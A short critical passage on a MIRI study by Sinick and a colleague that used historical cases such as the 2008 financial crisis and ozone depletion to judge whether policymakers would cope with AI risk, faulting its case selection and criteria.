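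The financial crisis of 2008 came closest. Sinick thought it showed that powerful people could be overconfident and neglect unlikely disasters, and that a danger could go unaddressed because no agency considered it part of its job. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would cope with AI. His account of it relied on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder.

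Sinick and his colleague rejected climate change and solar storms as cases partly by comparing them with their own estimate of the damage AI might do, although the size of that danger was disputed and AI takeover was a speculative risk. Someone who thought the danger much smaller would have kept different cases and might have reached a different verdict. The two researchers also barely examined the discovery that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which they thought might show governments solving a global problem surprisingly fast. Including it could have made the findings more hopeful.

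MIRI called several of the investigations shallow, published its correspondence and said that it could not yet draw confident conclusions. The study has a further weakness for the history of the 1980s, because none of its six criteria covers whether anyone warned officials or whether the officials believed the warning. In the fifth, MIRI assumes that policy-makers have strong personal reasons to act. Trump's posts of September 2026 illustrate that a politician who thinks the danger is a hoax will not feel those reasons, however much he would lose if he were wrong.
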